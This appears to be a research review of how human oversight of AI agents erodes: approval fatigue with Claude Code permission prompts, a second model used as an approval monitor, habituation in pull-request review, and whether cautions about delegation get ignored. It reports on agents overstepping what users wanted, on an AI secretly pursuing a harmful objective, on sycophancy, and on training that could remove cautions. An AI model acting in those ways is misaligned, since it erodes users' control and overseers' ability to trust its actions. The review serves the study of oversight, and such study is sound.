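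An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove fatigue, just as a high override rate doesn't. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Skimming could also be sensible for some work. Suppose a programmer's time is worth $90 an hour and a prompt takes ten seconds to read, which costs 25 cents. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, reading them all is worthwhile only if approving a dangerous one would lose more than $250. Deleting a company's live database would cost far more than that, so skimming makes sense only when the possible damage is small, such as the loss of a temporary file.

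Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, which is good evidence that they haven't stopped paying attention to the agent altogether. But a plan covers a whole task, so it is much more likely than a single command to contain something the user wants changed. Plans also appear less often, and users can compare them with what they asked for. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for single commands therefore doesn't measure how much repetition has reduced users' attention.

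Many users have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A user who clicks out of fatigue can then give the agent standing permission, much as the nurse and doctor who had correctly dismissed several false heart alarms went on to silence all of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

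In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.

Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear about more problems and face more prompts. Developers were somewhat more careful with sensitive files. Without close review, 36% often approved access to the internet or connected tools, while 21% often let the agent read passwords or other sensitive files.

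The survey relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and its sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. The survey also doesn't show whether the developers had ever been more careful.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's August post also reports an experiment that tested whether people catch a dangerous action. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

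Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts in ordinary work, so testers late in a session may barely have distinguished the dangerous command from a routine one.

Warning fatigue would produce this decline, but the decline accounts for little of the overall failure. If testers had kept refusing at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Most of the problem therefore existed near the start of the session. Some testers may have already habituated, in their own work or over the first few prompts. Others may not have understood the command or cared about it.

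The participants had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would not hurt them. Like the people who clicked through Firefox's warnings in a laboratory, they could reasonably feel safe in a purpose-built test environment. The 13.6% refusal rate probably underestimates how often people would refuse such a command on their own computers. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were equally low throughout.

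But differences between testers could explain that fall. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through prompts faster, so the testers who reached 50 may have been careless from the start. The post doesn't report how many testers reached 50, or whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command. A better test would assign people to see the command after either 5 or 50 prompts, and count those who left before reaching it. Long sessions also make people tired and keen to finish, which is different from growing used to prompts.

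Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which it promotes as letting agents work longer without interruption. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason for someone with no stake in the automated check to repeat the experiment. The finding that six in seven testers approved a clearly dangerous command would be alarming even if the true rate were half as high.

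### People who refused more often

People can do much better in a short session with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

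One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, then answered the prompts those rules produced.

| Group | Prompts per person | Share of prompts about overreach | Overreach prompts refused |
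|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about everything | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| Asked when a model flagged the action | 10 | 70% | 54% |
| Asked according to their own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% |

The first group refused 60% of the time, more than four times the testers' rate. The least objectionable overreach was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. They refused the other six actions 68% of the time.

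The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference mattered. Yan's participants faced 18 prompts rather than dozens, could understand all of them, and had just answered questions about similar actions. Overreach made up a large share of what they saw, while each tester saw one dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones. Most of Yan's cases were also matters of preference rather than obvious disasters.

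Fewer, better-targeted prompts didn't make people more careful in this study, although the cry-wolf and overload views both predict they would. Perhaps 18 prompts were too few to tire anyone, so there was no lost attention to restore. People may also have relaxed because they believed a model or their own rules had already screened the actions. The rules did little screening, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when asked. Yan added some people to the rule-setting group after random assignment, so that group's poor result is less certain.

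### Reviewers who approved more and wrote less

Approval prompts cover single actions, but people also judge an agent's finished work. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change to a project. A human reviewer may then approve it, ask for changes or just comment.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. It divided their 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025 into tenths, according to how many such reviews the person had already done.

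| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points while the number of comments fell by 22%. Part of this rise may come from comparing different people, because the later reviews come only from those who did many. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approval rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers came to approve more often, and 28% less often.

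Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, and so trusted it. They may have approved more to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have habituated and stopped inspecting the code closely.

Some evidence supports workload as an explanation. The typical wait between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, though this may only be because reviewers had stopped treating agents' work as urgent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

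The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that justified trust would have led people to approve more while inspecting just as thoroughly. This argument is weak because someone with good reason to trust a source should check it less, as an editor does with a reliable writer. Comments also measure the faults reviewers report rather than how hard they look, so a reviewer who read every line would still leave fewer comments on better code.

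Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, and by June the approval rate for agents' pull requests was about ten points higher than for people's. This is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but it fits both habituation to agents and improvement in the agents. If the agents had improved, approval should have risen with time, but it was more closely related to each reviewer's own experience. That supports habituation, though experience also grows with time, which makes the two hard to separate, and the typical reviewer did only 17 reviews. Approval could also have risen with experience because reviewers learned which tasks to give an agent.

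Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All four agents they examined individually received updates during 2025. Nobody can tell justified trust from fatigue without knowing how many faults reviewers missed at the beginning and end of the period.

A company could plant errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, to find out whether its reviewers still check what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, blocking the resulting actions, and recording how many the reviewers catch. It also points out that if people approve as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy specifies.

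### Approving automatically and interrupting more

People who use an agent a lot may shift from approving each action to interrupting the agent as it works. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic analysis from February 2026, in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message.

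*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, republished in The Greek Courier, 2026) describes this as a shift in how people oversee the agent. New users approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

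This makes the high rates of automatic approval less worrying, but an interruption rate per turn can mislead when turns differ in length. Suppose a new user's turns contain ten actions and an experienced user's contain 20. In 1,000 actions, the new user would interrupt five times and the experienced user 4.5 times. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

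People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting also works only for mistakes that take a while to unfold, such as redesigning the wrong page. If an agent deletes a file or leaks a password, stopping it a minute later doesn't undo the harm.

### Handing the approvals to a second model

Anthropic responded to the high approval rate by having another AI model do most of the approving. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) quotes the company's user guide on manual approval: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing." Anthropic introduced the automated check, called auto mode, as an option in March 2026. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, and timwei reports that an update on September 25 made it the default on every plan.

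In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without any check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second model reviews riskier actions, such as most commands. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's reasons for them, so the agent can't persuade it to approve them. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

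In the tester experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how its decisions overlapped with the testers':

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. So a person clicking through prompts adds almost nothing as a second safeguard. A person prompted only occasionally might add more, but the experiment didn't test that.

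In Anthropic's March tests, the check did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but too readily inferred that the user had consented. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

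Evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But some users deliberately approve by hand when the work is dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He noted, though, that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

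A better check can also lead people to let agents do more. At the experiment's rates, tired approvers would let through 86% of dangerous actions and the check 11%. If agents kept proposing dangerous actions at the same rate, fewer would get through in total unless people gave agents about eight times as much work. The increase so far seems much smaller. Anthropic reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. But *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that agents now work nine times longer between interruptions. Users may therefore find out later about the dangerous actions that do get through.

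Another way to reduce prompts is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and prompts the user during the work only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user still makes the final decision, but might also tire of reviewing a large batch of changes at the end of every session.

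By default, most Claude Code users now have a second model checking the first one's actions. Anthropic gave it that job when users stopped checking the actions themselves. On the available evidence, this probably made them safer, since many were approving nearly everything or had turned the prompts off. It also means that they no longer decide which actions need a closer look. Some take that role back for particular jobs. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for most of his work but verifies each action by hand when a session touches the company's live systems.

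## Whether an AI advisor's cautions about delegation would be ignored

No study has followed people for months as they received cautions about delegation, so any forecast of whether people would ignore such cautions has to rest on comparisons with other warnings and on short experiments with chat assistants.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason the cautions might matter. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI systems take over those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less leverage over them. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power, as long as companies and governments follow their own incentives. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to competitors that let AI systems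 make faster and better decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice the danger of delegating to AI in time and coordinate to stop it. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could use those profits to influence laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay written in response, argues more optimistically that if developers have solved alignment, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their actions were leading. They would learn that they were about to lose power, would want to keep it, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay's guess is that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or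 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Warning fatigue is not a strong objection to that argument. A president who asks whether a policy will cause the government to lose its power cares about the answer and rarely gets one like it, so a caution would be more like a hurricane warning than a pop-up. But many of the handovers that worry Kulveit and colleagues are routine business decisions. Fatigue is a much greater risk there, because an advisor that commented on all of them would have to repeat itself constantly.

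The two sides also disagree about how many handovers deserve a caution. According to the essay, people are often selfish and incompetent, so letting an aligned AI system decide could be good for them. If so, most cautions would be false alarms, and principals would be right to dismiss them. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, even a handover that goes well may contribute to the loss of human influence.

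### Why principals might stop heeding the cautions

If an advisor gave a caution at every delegation decision, its cautions would be frequent and similar. In the three-week phone experiment, fewer than five warnings a day were enough to make students much less careful. A manager might make only one or two delegation decisions a week, which leaves more time for attention to recover. But the manager may consult the same assistant all day, and its cautions would look like its other messages. The Batman experiment suggests that the manager could then become used to cautions about delegation before ever receiving one.

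Most delegations will also appear to turn out well, so a manager would probably remember the caution as a false alarm. The students who managed road salting gave up on an aid whose advice was still worth following, even though they found out every night whether it had been right. A manager would rarely find out whether the caution was right, because it is about people losing influence, not about the AI system doing the job badly. The system might choose excellent suppliers every year while the staff forget how to choose them.

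The harm is also hard to trace to any one decision. Suppose that each handover takes 1% of the influence a department's staff still have over its work. After 100 handovers, they would have about 37% left. Smokers and Ukrainians under air-raid alerts also rarely saw any harm come from ignoring a particular warning, and both groups responded less over time.

Finally, heeding a caution can be expensive. Suppose that delegating would save a company $100,000 but weaken human influence, causing $1 million of harm spread evenly over 10 million people. The company's director would bear ten cents of that harm. Delegating would be bad for society, but a director who considers only the company's interests would do it however carefully they read the caution.

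In this last case the principal doesn't mind harming strangers, so the problem isn't warning fatigue and a better-designed caution wouldn't solve it. An intent-aligned advisor might not even raise the subject. The essay responds that governments can regulate companies, and that so few states lead in AI that they should be able to coordinate. That may be right, but then regulation would prevent most of the harm, and the cautions would matter mainly as a way of persuading governments to act.

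### What an advisor could do that a siren cannot

Unlike an alarm, an AI advisor can judge each decision on its merits, explain its reasons and answer questions. These abilities make its cautions less likely to lose force quickly, though the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

The most promising way for an AI advisor to keep its cautions from being ignored is to stay silent when the risk is low. Limiting drug alerts to high-risk combinations seemed to help in Dutch intensive care units, though fewer, better-targeted prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. The advisor would also need to know which decisions are dangerous to delegate. Pharmacologists have studied which drugs interact badly, but nobody has comparable evidence about which delegations lead to a loss of human influence.

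Accuracy would help only if principals could recognise it. The road-salting students did better when they saw the chance of freezing, and an advisor could give similar estimates. It might say there is a 70% chance that, after two years, nobody on the staff could take the work back. Principals could compare that estimate with other decisions and later check whether it was right, which they could not do with a general statement that delegation reduces human influence.

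Changing the colours, symbols and movement of warnings slowed habituation in the phone experiment. Varying the wording of an AI advisor's cautions would probably slow it too, but perhaps by less, because a principal could recognise a rephrased objection from its first few words. The advisor would do better if it had something new to say about each decision.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports two studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. If cautions work the same way, explaining them would make people more likely to heed mistaken cautions as well as sound ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. It would therefore be safer for an advisor to cite past cases that the principal can look up than to rely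 on a fluent argument.

A principal who questions an AI advisor's caution has at least read it. Warnings that made people retype part of the message also held their attention much better than plain ones. But the principal has to be willing to discuss the caution, and a busy one can type "go ahead" instead.

The advisor could also look for signs of inattention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much. They also recommend planting errors. This is the better test, because people may decide faster when they know the work. An advisor could occasionally propose a delegation that its principal has already ruled out, and block it if the principal agrees. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the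 records to judge staff.

An advisor's cautions can be too persuasive. Chrome's redesigned warning made many more people turn back but did little to help them understand the danger. If an advisor's cautions about delegation had the same effect, its principal would delegate less to other AI systems but would let the advisor decide what to delegate. Cautions protect human influence only if people think about them and sometimes disagree, so the share that principals heed is an incomplete measure of success.

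### Experiments with caveats in chat assistants

Chat assistants already come with caveats, such as notices that they can make mistakes. These are much more general than a caution about delegation, but researchers have tested whether people heed them.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many beans or sweets were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from an AI model that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, and others saw it with uncertain words highlighted or without a direct answer.

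Of the three changes, only the disclaimer made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic questions. In general, the changes made people rely less on the AI model even when it was right. A blanket caution about delegation could likewise discourage useful handovers along with harmful ones. Each person answered only four questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the disclaimer would have kept working.

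Warnings can also change what people think of an AI system without protecting them from its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. One label said only that users were talking to an AI. Another warned of sycophancy, and a third also warned of its effects on relationships and well-being. The labels changed people's opinion of the AI and made them less dependent on it, but people remained just as susceptible to its influence. A principal might similarly agree that delegation is risky and delegate anyway.

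The most encouraging result comes from warnings about particular messages. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from an AI model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some participants, an interface called DISARM flagged manipulative messages, highlighted the relevant words, and explained the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the model's objective than those of participants without DISARM.

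It is plausible that specific warnings work and general ones don't, but the two experiments also used AI models that behaved differently and measured different kinds of influence. Finding out would require testing both kinds of warning on the same conversations.

In Smith and colleagues' pilot interviews, twelve people tried an early version that had tags under individual messages and a side panel listing every tactic used so far. They used the tags but rarely the panel, which they found overwhelming, and they were less interested in the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious. An AI advisor might therefore do better to mark the sentence in a proposal that gives away authority than to append a long list of risks. But each participant in the main experiment had only one conversation, so the 78% figure reflects warnings that were still new.

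*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) attributes the weakness of AI disclaimers partly to habituation, but the evidence is poor. Fifty-two people rated how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of short texts. The average was 3.40 out of 5 when the disclaimer was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Since people reported being influenced by a disclaimer that wasn't there, these ratings can't show whether they had learned to overlook disclaimers.

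Todkar observed that some participants had more confidence in the AI because its disclaimer made it seem honest about its limitations. This would be worth testing properly, because an advisor that cautions against relying on AI might seem so trustworthy that its principal lets it decide.

### Caveats that have disappeared

People can tire of cautions from AI models only if the models still give them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to AI models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how often the answers included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

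| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is large, although the figure for 2022 comes from a single model. The newer models may still have been careful, since the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor. That advice may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor.

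The reported share of answers with disclaimers fell similarly for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure seems too low. Google's 2025 model gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin images. Even if the other three models from that year had given none, the average across the four would have been about 10%.

Models were more likely to give a disclaimer when an image showed something serious, as a selective advisor should. They were worse at matching disclaimers to risk when answering written questions. The 2022 model gave disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be fatal.

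Nobody outside the companies knows why the disclaimers disappeared. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have thought them less necessary. But accuracy improved over the same years that disclaimers declined, so the two trends could be unrelated. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, suggests in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that companies competing for users may drop disclaimers to make their products seem more trustworthy.

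Companies can also keep a warning but make it easy to miss. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down warnings that the medical advice in its AI-generated search summaries may be wrong. Google has said that the summaries indicate when it is important to consult an expert.

### Whether training would remove unwelcome cautions

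Cautions could also disappear without any company deciding to remove them. Developers have commonly trained AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. They use the ratings to build a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, and then train the AI model to score well on it. If raters dislike cautions, this process could train an advisor to stop giving them.

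People seem to prefer agreeable advisors. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on such ratings, or kept whichever version brought users back, would be rewarding agreement.

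Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same incentive in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They searched for cases where Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

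The researchers then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with the preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers changed the frequency of disempowering answers little. This is mildly reassuring, because the preference model did not penalise answers that left decisions to the user. But it did not favour them either, so it would not protect cautions if something else in training discouraged them.

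The timing of the ratings matters too. Users gave fewer thumbs-up than average when they showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often with regret. Developers could therefore ask people to rate advice some weeks after receiving it. This might preserve cautions about sending an embarrassing message to a former partner, but it would do less for cautions about gradual disempowerment, because regret could take years or never come.

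Mitchell and colleagues describe a further problem, in which tired reviewers train AI systems to be harder to review. They argue that overseeing an AI agent gradually makes people worse at it. Reviewers lose practice at the underlying work, lose track of what the agent is doing, and begin to approve any plan that reads well. If the developer counts these approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next reviewer then has even less reason to stop and think. An advisor trained this way might learn to leave out cautions because they slow approval.

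Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues propose the loop and don't report observing it. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the user to judge the results, while an agent asks for permission to act. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show how quickly reviewers become less careful. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. That should reduce the influence of tired human reviewers, but it would also make it harder for attentive ones to correct a model.

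Even if developers protected cautions in training, customers could choose a different advisor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which most people prefer AI systems that play down the loss of human control. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but other people treat the warnings as an attack on their status and deny that those systems are more truthful. Cautions could fail in this scenario without warning fatigue, because most people have chosen advisors that don't give them.

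### Cautioning every time or only sometimes

How often an advisor should warn people depends on how well it can identify harmful decisions and how people respond when it warns them less often. An example with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 delegation decisions, of which 20 are harmful. If the advisor cautions against all of them and the principal heeds 5% of the cautions at random, the organisation avoids one harmful delegation and gives up 49 harmless ones. Now suppose the advisor cautions against only 50 decisions, including 16 of the harmful ones, and the principal heeds 40% of the cautions. The organisation avoids about six harmful delegations and gives up about 14 harmless ones.

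The selective advisor does much better in this example, even though it misses four of the harmful decisions. Its cautions are right 32% of the time, compared with 2% for the advisor that always gives a caution. But the result depends on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only one of them.

| Change | Harm avoided by cautioning every time | Harm avoided by cautioning 50 times |
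|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.4 |
| The advisor picks its 50 decisions no better than chance | 1 | 0.4 |
| The principal heeds only 5% of the selective cautions | 1 | 0.8 |
| The principal, when cautioned every time, heeds 5% overall but 40% of the cautions about harmful decisions | 8 | 6.4 |
| The same total harm is spread evenly over all 1,000 decisions | 1 | 0.4 |

The selective advisor can therefore fail because it has poor judgement or because the principal ignores it. The advisor doesn't need to be selective if the principal sorts cautions well, as the nurses in Philadelphia seem to have done with alarms. At a response rate of 40%, the selective advisor has to identify at least three of the 20 harmful decisions to do better than one that always gives a caution.

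A principal who trusts a selective advisor may also mistake its silence for approval, as a nurse may assume that a patient is fine because the monitor is quiet. Suppose the advisor identifies only eight of the harmful decisions, so its cautions prevent about three. If the principal is less careful as a result and approves three others that they would otherwise have stopped, the advisor will have achieved almost nothing.

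The last row of the table is the most troubling, because it is closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. If harm accumulates over many similar handovers, there is no set of 20 bad decisions to find. The selective advisor would avoid only 2% of the harm and the constant one only 5%, so an organisation in this position needs some way of reviewing its decisions as a group.

### Reviews and limits agreed in advance

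An advisor could save its cautions for a periodic review. If reviews were quarterly, managers would look at about 250 of the 1,000 decisions at a time. The advisor could report how many of the organisation's decisions AI systems now made and how this had changed. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measures for the whole economy, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised.

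A review would easily show a rise from 10% to 40% in a year, though no single caution would have revealed it. Three months between reviews would also give managers' attention much more time to recover than the day or weekend between sessions in the phone experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents, which could finish a unit of work and then present all the changes together.

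The disadvantage is that a review comes after the decision. If managers identified half of the 20 harmful delegations and could reverse 60% of those, they would undo six, about as many as the selective advisor prevented. If they could reverse only 10%, they would undo one. Reversal becomes harder once the people who used to do the work have left or forgotten how. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff regularly do their tasks without AI to keep their skills, which would also make it easier to take the work back. This practice would take up some of the time that delegation was meant to save.

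A principal can also set limits before a decision arises. A board might let an AI system choose suppliers for contracts under $50,000 but require a person to approve every dismissal. The advisor would then need to give a warning only when a proposal crossed a limit. The board would already have taken time to discuss the limits, so less would depend on whether a busy manager was paying attention.

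Limits work best when they forbid something or require someone else's agreement. A rule that only made the assistant ask first did little to stop overreach in Yan's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that no one who benefits from approving an AI system's work should oversee it. For delegation, this could mean that someone other than the manager whose budget would shrink decides whether to cross the limit.

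A limit that binds only one organisation still puts it at a disadvantage. The director in the earlier example would give up $100,000 by refusing to delegate, while competitors that delegated kept their savings. A law that bound them all would remove that disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues think such restrictions would mostly delay delegation, because the incentive to get around them grows with the value they sacrifice. Countries that imposed them might also fall behind those that did not.

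Principals could also gradually weaken their own limits. A board that raised the $50,000 threshold slightly at every quarterly review would again be handing over control in small steps, each of which might seem reasonable. It could guard against this by comparing each proposed threshold with the original instead of the current one, or by requiring a shareholder vote. Both would slow the adoption of AI systems that had proved reliable, so the board would have to decide how much delay to accept.
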